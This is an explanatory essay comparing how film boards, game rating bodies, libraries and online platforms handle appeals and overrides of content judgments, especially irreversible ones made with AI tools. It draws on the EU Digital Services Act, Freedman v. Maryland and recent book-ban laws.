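# Appeals and overrides when AI systems make content judgments that cannot be undone: lessons from film, game and library review

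## Who decides what people may watch, play, read and post

Content review means deciding whether a film, game, book or online post may be available, and to whom. Film boards have done this for more than a century, and public libraries for longer. Video game rating bodies followed in the 1990s, and the large online platforms built review departments in the 2000s. Software now does a growing share of the work. AI systems take down posts, close accounts and produce notes that film examiners use to set age ratings. Staff in at least one American school district have used a chatbot to pick library books for removal.

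A *content judgment* is any decision about whether a work, post or account may be available, or to whom. *Classification* is the rating of a film, game or publication by suitable age, or its refusal. *Moderation* is a platform's enforcement of its own rules, or of the law, on what users post. An *appeal* is a review that begins when someone objects to a content judgment. In an *override*, someone with authority over the decision replaces it, whether or not anyone has objected. An *irreversible judgment* causes a loss that a later reversal cannot repair, as when a platform deletes the only copy of a video.

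Most content judgments have two steps: describing the content (a stabbing in the fortieth minute, with visible blood) and applying a rule to that description (the guidelines rate this 15). Much of the difference between film boards, game bodies, libraries and platforms is in who or what carries out each step.

### Film boards: a rating before release

The British film industry founded the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) in 1912, and it remains independent of government. According to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, at least two examiners, called Compliance Officers, usually watch a film meant for cinemas and recommend an age rating under published guidelines. A manager approves most of these recommendations. Borderline films and those that raise a policy question can go as high as the chief executive and the president. The board revises the guidelines every four to five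 years after consulting the public, and for the 2023 round it surveyed 12,000 people.

The British Board of Film Classification has a small caseload by online standards. In 2025 it classified 1,315 feature films for cinemas, the most in its history. It gave 45% of them a 15 rating and 4% an 18 rating.

The legal force of a British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rating depends on how the film is released. In cinemas it comes from local councils, because the board itself has no power to keep a child out. Councils license cinemas, and each licence must carry a condition that normally ties children's admission to the board's ratings. A council can also change a rating for its own area or ban the film there, as the BBFC explains. For DVDs and Blu-rays, the Video Recordings Act 1984 makes the ratings legal limits on sale. No law obliges streaming services to show BBFC ratings, so Netflix,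 Prime Video and others do so by voluntary agreement, and the ratings there are only advice.

Australia gives its ratings legal force more directly. The government appoints the members of its Classification Board, a statutory body. The lower ratings (G, PG and M) are advisory. MA 15+ and R 18+ carry legal age limits, and it is illegal to sell or publicly show a film the Board has refused to classify.

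American film ratings have no legal force. The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large studios, runs the Classification and Rating Administration with the cinema owners' association. The raters are parents, who watch a film and vote on a rating from G to NC-17. Producers submit their films voluntarily, and a producer who dislikes the result may cut the film, appeal, or release it without a rating. Many cinemas, however, decline to show unrated films.

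### Games: a questionnaire and an algorithm

Publishers of boxed games help describe their games' content for rating. Under PEGI (Pan European Game Information), the rating system in most of Europe, the publisher answers a questionnaire about violence, sex, bad language and similar content, and software turns the answers into a provisional rating. People then check that rating against the game. According to PEGI, the Dutch institute NICAM reviews games rated 3 and 7, the VSC Rating Board in Britain reviews those rated 12, 16 and 18, and either may change the rating. In the United States, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), an industry body, issues a rating, and the publisher can accept it or change the game and resubmit it. After release, the ESRB may play-test the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything.

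Human review of this kind could not keep up with phone games. For *Part 7* of an oral history written for the ESRB's anniversary, Harris (2020) interviewed the staff who built the alternative. In 2010 Pat Vance, the ESRB's head, asked the ratings department to break its judgment down into multiple-choice questions whose answers an algorithm could convert into a rating. Two colleagues recall being sure it would never work. The ESRB rewrote the questions and the matrix of answers many times before trying the system on downloadable console games in April 2011. App stores wanted ratings for the whole world, so Vance proposed using one set of questions with a different algorithm for each region, since Americans, for example, weigh nudity more heavily than Europeans do. The ESRB, PEGI and the German and Brazilian rating bodies announced the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in January 2014.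 Google Play switched on the IARC system in March 2015, and Vance recalls that it rated more games that day than the ESRB had in its entire history.

Developers can fill in the IARC questionnaire only while uploading a game or app to a participating shop. The software runs their answers through a separate algorithm for each rating authority and immediately issues an age category and content descriptors for every region, along with notices about features such as in-game purchases or location sharing. The shops pay for the service, which is free for developers. According to IARC's *FAQs*, no rating authority reviews the product before release.

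Accuracy at launch thus depends on the developer's honesty and care. The rating authorities monitor ratings afterwards, and IARC sends corrections straight into the shops' systems. A developer who thinks a rating is wrong can request a check, with an explanation and, if necessary, video clips or a copy of the game. IARC confines the method mainly to digital products because a rating is much easier to change on a shop page than on a printed box. Its designers accepted more errors at the start because they had made errors easy to correct, though a correction comes too late for a child who has already played the game.

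### Libraries: a policy, a form and a committee

Libraries rely on a *selection policy* rather than an age-rating office. This written document, usually adopted by the library's governing board, sets out who chooses books and by what criteria: professional reviews, local demand, the age of the readers, and the needs of the curriculum. The librarian applies it to far more titles than the library can afford, so most rejections consist of not buying a book, which seldom leaves a decision that anyone could dispute.

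When a reader or parent wants a library to remove a book, staff commonly talk with the person first. If that fails, the person files a formal *request for reconsideration*. The form asks for the title, the objection, whether the person has read the whole work, and whether the library should remove the book, move it to a section for older readers, or restrict who may borrow it. A review committee, often of librarians and teachers and sometimes with parents, reads the whole book, consults published reviews and judges it against the selection policy. The committee then sends a written recommendation to the director or superintendent, and a dissatisfied party can usually appeal to the governing board. The American Library Association advises keeping the book on the shelf in the meantime. Practice varies, and some American states have written their own procedures for school libraries into law.

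A person who asks a library to review an item typically wants access to it restricted, while a film distributor who contests a rating wants a wider audience. Online platforms receive both kinds of request.

### Platforms: the path of one post

Suppose a woman uploads a clip of a street attack to a large video platform, with a caption condemning the attack. One way the platform may check the clip is to compare it with a *matching bank*, a store of digital fingerprints. These are short codes computed from images or videos that the platform or its partners have already judged. If the clip's fingerprint is close enough to a stored one, the system treats the clip as a copy and applies the earlier judgment to it. The fingerprint covers only the footage, so her caption doesn't affect the result.

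A *classifier*, a model trained on many labelled examples, works without an earlier copy of the clip. It computes a score, say 0.93, for how likely the clip is to break the rule on graphic violence. The company sets the cut-offs, so the system may remove everything above one score, queue a middle band for human reviewers and leave the rest alone. A large language model can instead assess the clip and caption against the written rule and give reasons for its verdict. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is moving more of its enforcement to newer AI systems. Other users can also report the clip, which sends it to a reviewer or a model.

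If the clip matches, the penalty can extend well beyond that one post. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024), a legal scholar's guide to the European rules, sorts penalties into restrictions on the visibility of content, the user's earnings, the use of the service, and the account itself.

In the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union (2022) laid down what the company owes her from here on. Under Article 17 it must send a clear and specific statement of reasons, at the latest on the date the restriction begins. The statement has to cover:

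- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory;
- the facts behind the decision, and any use of automated means to detect the clip or decide on it;
- the law or house rule at issue, with an explanation of why the clip breaks it;
- the ways to contest the decision.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), even small hosting companies must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict their content. The duty does not apply if the company has no electronic contact details for the user or if the content is bulk deceptive advertising, and official orders that meet the DSA's requirements follow separate rules. Software may write the statement, and Husovec expects the biggest platforms to automate it. Deciding what counts as a restriction is harder. Husovec thinks a company that demotes items on a list must notify each uploader, but one that redesigns its recommendations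 to show less violence in general only has to disclose the change to the public.

Article 20 gives the woman at least six months to complain to the company, electronically and free of charge. A person who reported a post that the company left up has the same right. If the complaint shows sufficient grounds, the company must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. Husovec infers from the duty to reverse that the company may disable the clip at first but may not delete it until the complaint period ends. Article 20 does not state this explicitly.

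The notice often links to the complaint form. Companies usually review complaints with the same tools and structures they used for the original decision, according to TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from the professional association of moderation staff. This keeps the two reviews consistent, but it can also repeat whatever caused a mistake in the first.

Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the woman may take the dispute to any certified body with expertise in the matter, without first complaining to the company. The body must be independent of platforms and users, and has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the company pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the company nothing unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. She can go to court at any stage. The European Commission's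 *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies, and Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, announced another in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026).

Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply the platform's own rules along with the law, and their decisions are not binding. The parties need only "engage, in good faith". Husovec reads this as making the decisions "systemically but not individually binding", so a company may reject one result but breaches the DSA if it keeps ignoring results without justification. Other commentators hold that good faith only requires taking part, so a company could pay the fees and reject every decision against it. Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to small firms unless their platform is among the very large ones.

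### Automation inside classification

Film boards have begun to automate as well. Before the streaming service HBO Max opened in Britain on 26 March 2026, the BBFC had agreed to rate everything on it, and for the first time it used an AI tool that it had developed itself. The tool generates detailed metadata that points human reviewers to violence, nudity, bad language and other issues in each title. Compliance Officers keep sole responsibility for the final rating and the short content advice that goes with it. In terms of the two steps, the tool helps describe the content and people apply the rule. It is unclear from the BBFC announcement whether officers still watched every title in full.

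The board finished the catalogue in six months and estimates that without the tool the work would have taken about 1,570 officer working days, roughly what a dozen officers would get through in the same period. The saving is that estimate minus the days officers spent on the tool's notes and on their own decisions. The announcement gives no figure for those days.

The trade magazine Broadcast reports that the BBFC tested the technology beforehand on its nine main content issues, and *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (Roseveare, 2026) adds that the titles were not used to train it. Neither account includes an error rate. Omissions are the errors to worry about, because an officer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds but may never look at a scene that the tool failed to mark.

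The board has also piloted the reverse arrangement with CLEARD, a tool announced for streaming and video on demand (BBFC, 2025). One expert watches a title and records the metadata, and software then generates age ratings for several countries. This is close to IARC's design, except that a trained viewer replaces the developer. A third tool, Mira, scans video and records the strength, severity and timing of each issue. The BBFC won a government grant of £988,856 to develop it. Combining a scanner like Mira with a rating engine like CLEARD could automate both steps, although the board describes human oversight as essential.

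Boards are also handing the first decision to the companies whose content they rate. Netflix and Prime Video now produce BBFC ratings in-house, and the BBFC audits Prime Video's decisions and trains its staff. HBO Max is due to follow for future releases. Australian law goes further. According to Australian Classification's *Industry classifications*, a company may use an approved tool, an accredited classifier or a broadcaster's existing decision instead of applying to the Board. The official definition of a tool covers an interface through which "a person or artificial intelligence" classifies content. The four approved tools come from IARC, Netflix, Amazon and Spherex. The tools' decisions go straight into the national database. Officials audit the tools afterwards, and anyone may complain about a rating.

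### Four differences between the institutions

| | Timing of review | Who brings the material | Effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cinema film | Before release | Film distributors | Age limits through cinema licences | Private board, subject to councils |
| Australian film | Before release | Distributors and streaming services | Advice, age limits or prohibition | Public board, or industry under public rules |
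| IARC game or app | Instant rating before release, monitoring after | Developers in very large numbers | Mostly advice | Industry and government rating bodies |
| Library book | Selection before, reconsideration after | Librarians; then a reader or parent | Presence in one collection | Usually a public body |
| Platform post | Mostly after posting | Millions of users | Removal, lost income or a closed account | Private company, subject to law |

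Who is harmed by a mistake depends on whether review happens before or after release. A film board holds a film back while it deliberates, so the distributor can argue its case before the film has an audience. A platform that reviews material after posting lets harmful material circulate until a person or an automated system catches it, and a wrongful removal cuts a speaker off from people who were already watching.

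A film distributor knows the guidelines, can afford advice and can submit a new cut, whereas most people who lose a post have never read the rule it broke. The number of cases also differs. According to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, or about 226,000 a day, while the British film board handles three or four cinema features a day.

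An error can do more harm when a judgment prohibits something than when it only advises. A parent who disagrees with an advisory rating can ignore it, but nobody can ignore a refused classification or a closed account. A method that is good enough for an app's age label may therefore be too crude for a ban.

Public bodies and private companies also differ in who sets their rules. A public library in the United States has to respect the First Amendment, and Australia's Board applies criteria set by law. A platform writes most of its own rules. According to the same Commission figures, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. The woman in Lyon would almost certainly be contesting a rule the company wrote, and she would first have to complain to that company.

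## Irreversibility: when a later correction comes too late

Some content judgments are irreversible because nobody can change them any more, for example when the company has erased the account or its rules allow no further review. Others can still be changed, but too late to repair the harm. If a platform restores a campaign video the day after the election, it has fully reversed its decision but given the candidate almost nothing back. The two problems need different remedies, since keeping the data makes it possible to restore an account, but only a fast decision would have helped the candidate.

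A case from March 2026 shows both problems. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion under its fraud and deception rules. She appealed and lost a week later. Meta replied, "All your information will be permanently deleted," and ruled out another review. If Meta had kept the data and reversed its decision in the summer, she could have recovered her accounts, but probably not the pupils who had found another teacher by then.

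### What a reversal cannot bring back

Erased data is the clearest loss. Someone in Hanson's position can upload her lessons again from her own copies, but her followers, comments and messages exist only on the company's servers. But people also say "deleted" when they mean "locked". Constantin describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, and then restored again. Meta could do this only because it still had the data. Leaving content up can be just as irreversible. Once strangers have downloaded an intimate image, the platform can remove its own copy but can't remove the copies they saved.

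Some speech is useful for only a few days or hours, such as a call to a demonstration or a reply to an accusation just before polling day. If it is removed and restored too late, its audience no longer needs it. Harmful posts can do their damage just as quickly. A false report that a polling station has closed does all its harm by the evening, and a threat can take less than an hour to frighten a witness out of testifying.

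Nobody can measure the loss of works that never appear. A distributor who expects trouble may skip a territory, and a studio may drop a script because of the rating it would probably get. Neither choice leaves a decision that anyone could appeal. Schools similarly removed vast numbers of books in 2024–25 for fear of legislation, according to School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report*. Permissive moderation can also suppress work, because a journalist who gets threats under every article may stop writing.

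A platform cannot control what the police do with a report. American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to the police. If a report was mistaken, the platform can say so, but by then officers may have searched a home and the neighbours may know why. The accusation does damage even without a search. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, and it turned out that hackers had seized them. Constantin reports that she sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator but got nowhere until The New York Times intervened. A failure to report can be far worse, because a child's abuse may continue.

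Lost income can be hard to recover, even though money can replace it, because the owner has to prove what the account would have earned and find someone who is obliged to pay. Sometimes it isn't even clear whether a removal lowers or raises income. Alan Gratz, whose novel a Florida school board banned, thought the notoriety might increase his own sales, according to CBS News' *Book called "Ban This Book" is now banned in Florida*, though he said most banned books and their authors suffer. Leaving an account up can also cost people money, since the victims of an account that really is running a fraud may never recover their savings.

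The loss of atrocity records affects people who had no part in the dispute. For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts cited in its own reports and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11%, were no longer online. A dead link does not prove that the platform destroyed the file, and some uploaders may have removed posts themselves. But an investigator who has only a copy from elsewhere may lack the upload time and account details needed to authenticate it. Keeping footage public also carries permanent risks, since it may show a witness's face to the people who committed the crime. A platform can reduce both dangers by hiding the footage from the public and keeping the file for investigators.

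### A simple model of delay

Suppose that a work's value to its audience halves every *h* days. After *d* days offline, the work keeps 2^(−d/h) of the value it had when it was taken down and loses the remaining 1 − 2^(−d/h). In a 65-day delay, a news post with a half-life of seven days loses over 99% of its value, while a film with a half-life of two years loses about 6%.

| Half-life of the work | Lost after 1 day | Lost after 7 days | Lost after 65 days |
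|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9% | 50% | over 99% |
| 90 days | 0.8% | 5% | 39% |
| 2 years | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6% |

The formula also gives the longest delay that keeps the loss below a chosen level. For a 10% loss, that is about 0.15 × *h* days, or 111 days for the film and about 25 hours for the post. An appeal process that is fast enough for a film distributor may therefore be too slow to help someone posting about today's protest, even if every decision is correct.

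The half-lives are illustrations, not measurements, and value does not always decline along a smooth curve. An election video keeps most of its value until the polls close, then loses nearly all of it at once. War footage may become more valuable years later, when a court opens a case. A film that people will watch for decades can still lose much of its cinema income by missing its opening weekend. The model also leaves out the effect on other speakers, who may keep quiet after seeing the decision.

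The largest omission is the harm that a removal prevents, but the same formula can describe it. If a post's remaining harm has a half-life of seven days, a platform that removes the post after 65 days prevents less than 1% of the total harm.

### Freedman v. Maryland: making the censor hurry

American judges dealt with this kind of delay in a film censorship case. Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film except newsreels to a State Board of Censors before showing it. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, set out to test the law by showing the French film *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. The state conceded that it would have licensed the film, but a court still convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

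The Maryland board had no deadline. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court, and the film stayed off the screen until the exhibitor won. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final victory six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors had reason to get that far, so a rejection could be final in practice. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that one cinema may have too little at stake in one film to pay for a long lawsuit, and that a distributor could show the film in most of the country without trouble.

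The Court let states go on requiring exhibitors to submit films in advance, on three conditions:

- The censor bears the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a specified brief period, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
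- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Under these conditions a board cannot ban a film by doing nothing. The exhibitor no longer has to start the lawsuit, and the board has to persuade a judge.

The Court set no rigid time limits, but it pointed to a model, a New York procedure against obscene books under which a hearing took place one day after the two sides had set out their dispute and a decision followed within two days of the hearing's end. It also suggested letting exhibitors submit films early enough to get a ruling before opening night, because an exhibitor who won later might have missed the best time to show the film. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an administrative stage of 50 to 57 days before the case reached a court was too long.

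Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed that Freedman should win but rejected censorship "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". Their objection is partly persuasive for short-lived speech. In the delay model, a three-day ban removes about a quarter of the value of a post with a seven-day half-life.

The *Freedman* conditions bind American governments, not private platforms, but platforms do poorly by that standard. A user whose post is removed normally has to start the dispute herself, and the post stays down while she waits. The Court criticised both features in Maryland's law. In Europe, an outside dispute body may then take months to decide. Unlike Maryland's censors, however, platforms may find a harmful post when it is already spreading. Courts also could not hear nearly as many disputes as users bring in Europe.

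### Books on and off the shelf during review

Libraries have a similar safeguard that doesn't require a court. The American Library Association advises keeping a challenged book on the shelf and, according to a copy of the guidance from the St. Joseph County Public Library, leaving access to it unrestricted during the review. Readers can therefore still borrow the book while the person who objects waits for a decision. The reasoning is that a librarian has already judged the book against the selection policy, so it should stay available until someone shows that the judgment was wrong.

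State laws on library books now conflict. At least eight states had passed "freedom to read" laws by January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Under New Jersey's law, reproduced in the NJ State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2024), a challenged book in a school library must stay available to borrow until the board of education makes its final decision. The review committee has 60 school days to report, counted from the next regular board meeting, and nobody can challenge the same book again for at least a year. *New Jersey becomes latest state to prohibit bans on books* (Keating, 2024) describes a review that took four months and ended with all five challenged books staying. If the school had removed them first, its students would have lost them for much of a school year because of objections that failed.

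Texas took the opposite course in 2025 with SB 13, which lets any parent, district employee or resident challenge a book. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Guidance Document for Senate Bill (SB) 13 Library Materials Policy* (2025), the district must block students' access to the book from when it receives the challenge until it acts on it. The challenger has to identify how the book breaks the library standards, but nobody has to check the allegation before the district blocks access. An advisory council then has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, and the school board may not vote until its next open meeting. A single resident can therefore keep a book from students for about three months. If the board keeps the book, the district ignores new challenges to it for two years.

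EveryLibrary's *Texas School Bans Students from the Library*, a campaign page against the law, reports that the New Braunfels school board temporarily suspended access to all its secondary school libraries instead of removing only the challenged titles.

Florida's rule is narrower. The Florida Senate's *Duties of district school board, district school superintendent; and school principal* (2024) requires a school to remove material within five school days of an objection that it is pornographic or depicts sexual conduct, and to keep it from students at that school until the district resolves the objection. An objection only that a book is unsuitable for its readers' age does not trigger this removal. The statute sets no deadline for the district's decision, so a temporary removal may last a long time.

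A lawsuit over House Bill 1069, the 2023 Florida law behind many of the removals, may change which books schools have to remove. According to Jensen (2025), in *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now*, a federal judge ruled for the publisher Penguin Random House and others in August 2025 and found none of the disputed books obscene. The state appealed. Whether a book should be available during a review is a separate question from whether it is obscene.

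It is hard to say how much these laws changed daily practice, because many schools had already stopped following the recommended procedure. School Library Journal reports that only 4% of the books banned in 2021–22 went through it. K-12 Dive gives a total of 6,870 bans for 2024–25. Both figures come from PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns against book bans. *The Normalization of Book Banning*, its report, includes books "banned pending investigation" in the 2024–25 total. This is a reasonable way to measure access on a given day, but we can't tell from the total how many books were removed permanently and how many may return within weeks.

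There is a serious argument for removing a book during review. A child who borrows a harmful book in the meantime cannot unread it, whereas a book missing from a school shelf for 90 days is often still available in shops or at a public library. Not every pupil can get it there, though, and one who is about to leave the school may need it within those 90 days. The weakest point of the Texas rule is that it allows removal on an allegation alone. If a librarian had to check each objection within a day or two, the school could quickly remove a book when some evidence supported the objection and keep the others on the shelf.

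### Hiding content without destroying it

Platforms have more choices than a school with one copy of a book. They can put a warning screen over a post, limit it to adults, turn off sharing or stop recommending it. The uploader of the street attack clip had condemned the attack in the caption. If the platform added a warning screen and stopped recommending the clip, people looking for news of the attack could still find it while a reviewer read the caption. Blurring the victim's face would protect the person the clip is most likely to hurt.

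A temporary restriction needs an end date, or it becomes permanent through neglect. A platform could decide in advance to restore an ordinary post automatically if nobody has reviewed it within, say, two days. For a suspected intimate image, the sensible default is to keep it hidden until someone has made a decision.

A platform can restore removed content only if it has kept the data. Libraries face the same issue with printed books. The American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration* advises librarians whose state forces them to withdraw books to keep detailed records and, if possible, store the books securely, so that the books can return to the shelves if a court overturns the law. Under the Texas Education Agency's model policy, by contrast, the district disposes of books that a school board removes after the annual inventory, using its property procedures.

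The company should keep the data long enough for the slowest route of appeal. A European user who complains at the end of the six months allowed and then takes a complex case to an outside body may need the data for about a year, plus the time the company takes to handle the complaint. Husovec infers a ban on early deletion from the Digital Services Act, but it would cover only the first half of that year. The company should also keep the followers, comments and upload details, because the video file alone is not enough to restore a business or a piece of evidence.

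Retaining content can also harm people. A woman whose former partner posted an intimate image wants the company to destroy the file, and a leak from the archive would repeat the original harm. Even large platforms are vulnerable to attack, and Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. One compromise is to destroy the image early but keep its digital fingerprint, a record of the decision and the rest of the account. A later reviewer could not see the image, which would make a mistake harder to correct. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for this kind of material, unless the police need the file.

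### Do irreversible judgments need stronger proof?

The intuitive view that decision-makers should be surer when a decision is harder to undo depends on several premises, some of which are weaker than they seem.

Irreversibility is only a rough guide to the size of a loss, so a decision-maker has to ask how much is lost for good. Of two otherwise identical mistakes, the one nobody can repair is worse. But erasing a duplicate holiday photo is irreversible and trivial, while a shop whose account is wrongly locked may lose its Christmas sales even though the company later restores every file.

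Demanding stronger proof will prevent wrongful removals, but with the same evidence it will also leave more rule-breaking content up, so the argument can't assume that it will reduce mistakes overall. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools banned the accounts in the disputed cases. But a wrongly hidden joke and a wrongly erased business each count as one mistake in these figures, so they can't show whether irreversible errors have become rarer.

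The weakest premise is that wrongly leaving content up does less permanent harm than wrongly removing it. The threshold for removal depends on how these harms compare. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *L* the lasting loss from removing a post that doesn't, and *H* the lasting harm from leaving up one that does. Removal has the lower expected loss when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when p is greater than L / (L + H). This threshold is 50% if *L* and *H* are equal, 90% if *L* is nine times *H*, and 10% if *H* is nine times *L*.

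Irreversibility therefore raises the proof required for removal only when removing the content would do more irreversible harm than leaving it up. With a suspected intimate image, the person in the picture can never get back copies that have spread, while the uploader usually loses little by waiting, so fairly modest evidence justifies hiding it at once. The same goes for a credible threat against a named person. The objection from harm to victims succeeds in these cases, and a general rule requiring more proof before any irreversible removal would be a bad one.

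Yet the objection supports hiding the content, which is different from destroying it. Suppose a platform has frozen an account it suspects of fraud. Any fraud has stopped, so erasing the account would prevent little further harm, but erasing it by mistake would destroy years of work. If the harm prevented is a twentieth of that loss, the formula gives a threshold of about 95% for erasure. The case for requiring stronger proof is therefore much better for erasing the account than for hiding a post. It is weaker for material like intimate images, because the stored copy is itself a danger to someone.

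In *Freedman*, the Court placed the burden of proof on the censor, so the censor loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Court did not settle how high the standard of proof should be, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, but it did not require near-certainty.

The formula is hard to apply on real platforms. A company can treat a classifier's score of 0.93 as a 93% chance of a violation only if it has checked that about 93 in 100 posts with that score break the rule. There is also no common unit for comparing the harm of a lost business with the harm of a frightened witness. And a low standard for hiding a post is fair only if someone reviews the decision while the post still matters. If a post has a seven-day half-life, the review has to happen within about a day to keep the loss under 10%.

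## Contestability: what a person needs in order to dispute a decision

A fast review is little use to someone who doesn't know what to argue. If a platform tells the woman with the street attack clip only that she broke its rules, she can appeal within a minute, but she won't know whether to defend the footage, the caption or an earlier post. *Contestability* means the conditions that let an affected person dispute a decision effectively. She needs to know the decision and the reasons for it. She also needs a right to object, access to the evidence and a chance to answer it, and whoever decides has to consider her answer.

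An accurate explanation can still be useless in a dispute. "Our classifier scored your video 0.93" explains a removal but gives the uploader nothing to argue with. Transparency mostly serves the public. Quarterly figures on closed accounts, for example, help researchers and regulators but not the owner of one closed account. An appeal procedure doesn't by itself give people the information they need to use it. Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, could appeal, but to contest a finding of fraud she would have had to know which advert or message looked fraudulent.

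*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions. American proposals at the time dealt largely with checks on whole systems before anyone used them. Kaminski and Urban wanted to add a right modelled on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. European data protection law already contains such a right for some fully automated decisions, though it hardly specifies what contesting involves. The paper sorts schemes for contesting decisions along two axes, one from precise rules (decide within 90 days) to loose standards (decide in good time), and the other from schemes that only lay down a procedure to schemes that also settle what counts as a good objection. The Digital Services Act is mostly procedural, because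 the company still writes most of the rules that the user is accused of breaking.

In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller analysed what people took contestability to mean in submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which listed it as a separate principle. The submitters disagreed about what it required, but they described processes much like the existing ways of challenging a human official. Kars Alfrink and colleagues use the term more broadly in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), calling for systems that stay open to human intervention from design onwards. That would include public debate about a draft rule, which may prevent many bad decisions but doesn't help someone who has already lost their account.

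### Notice and reasons: a closed Instagram account

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Oversight Board's first ruling on a closed account. The Board is a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its content decisions. In 2025 Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a woman journalist. When she complained through people she knew at Meta, reviewers removed only a sexual insult against her. They found the threats after her contacts raised the matter again. The account had slightly too few strikes (recorded violations) to trigger closure, so Meta relied on a separate rule for severe safety risks. The Board agreed with Meta about the account and all five posts the company had referred.

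Meta itself referred the case to the Board, which received no statement from the account holder. Board member McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users cannot bring such cases because the Board does not yet have a mandate to accept them.

They could still send comments, and the Board received more than 750 that met its terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or who thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Some had received no explanation, and others had lost an appeal moments after sending it. The comments can't show how often Meta closes accounts wrongly, since people with a grievance are the most likely to write, but they do show that someone accused of a serious crime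 can't rebut the accusation without knowing which picture it is about.

People also need notice of the rules themselves, and the Board found that Meta's published rules contradicted each other. One page said that a 30-day restriction on creating content applied after five strikes, while another said ten. On Instagram, the only temporary penalty for violations was a ban on live broadcasting. Meta had imposed it on this account ten times, but it gave little warning to someone who posts pictures. The Board thought that Meta's slowness had hurt the account holder as well as the journalist, because earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour.

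Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the whole industry instead of making formal recommendations, which Meta has committed to answer in public. Under these principles, companies that impose a penalty should tell the user at the time, in a language the user understands, which rule they applied, what the penalty is and what the options for appeal are. They should also disclose what part automation and any government request played in the decision. Someone who has lost an account should still be able to read the reasons, for example on a status page that stays open. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, wants Meta to allow appeals against every violation.

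A usable notice identifies the post and the part of it that broke the rule, because the rule's name alone is not enough. "Fraud and deception", for example, might refer to a price, a testimonial or a message that a hacker sent. The journalist also contested a decision, Meta's failure to act on the threats, but she could do so only because she had contacts inside the company. The Board therefore wants platforms to open dedicated channels for journalists and other likely targets.

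### Who may object

A person with a good argument may still lack *standing*, the legal right to bring a case. Australian law allows the minister, whoever applied for the classification, the publisher, and "a person aggrieved by the decision" to ask for a review of a classification (Classification Review Board, 2025). The last category can be read broadly. Bernard Gaynor, a conservative campaigner, had neither written nor published the graphic memoir *Gender Queer*, but the Review Board took up his objection to its rating. It also let other people and organisations apply for standing as interested parties, and Australia's library association argued against him.

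In the United States, the dispute has been about whether readers have any legal right to assert when a library removes books. In 1976 the school board of Island Trees, on Long Island, removed nine books from its school libraries, including *Slaughterhouse-Five*. It had appointed a committee of parents and staff, then rejected most of their advice without giving reasons. Five students sued. In *Island Trees v. Pico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let their case go to trial. Justice William Brennan wrote that a school board may not remove books because it dislikes the ideas in them, though it may remove books that are vulgar or educationally unsuitable. No majority joined that reasoning, and judges have since disagreed about how far it binds them.

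Seven users of the public library in Llano County, Texas, relied on that line of cases when they sued over the removal of 17 books, including *Caste*, about racism in America, and *I Broke My Butt!* A district judge found that they had standing, because they had tried to borrow the books and failed, and ordered the county to put the books back. In May 2025 the full Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dismissed their free speech claims. Ten of its 17 judges held that the right to receive information does not extend to a library's choice of books, so the readers could not use that right to challenge the removals. Seven of the ten added that the collection is the government's own speech.

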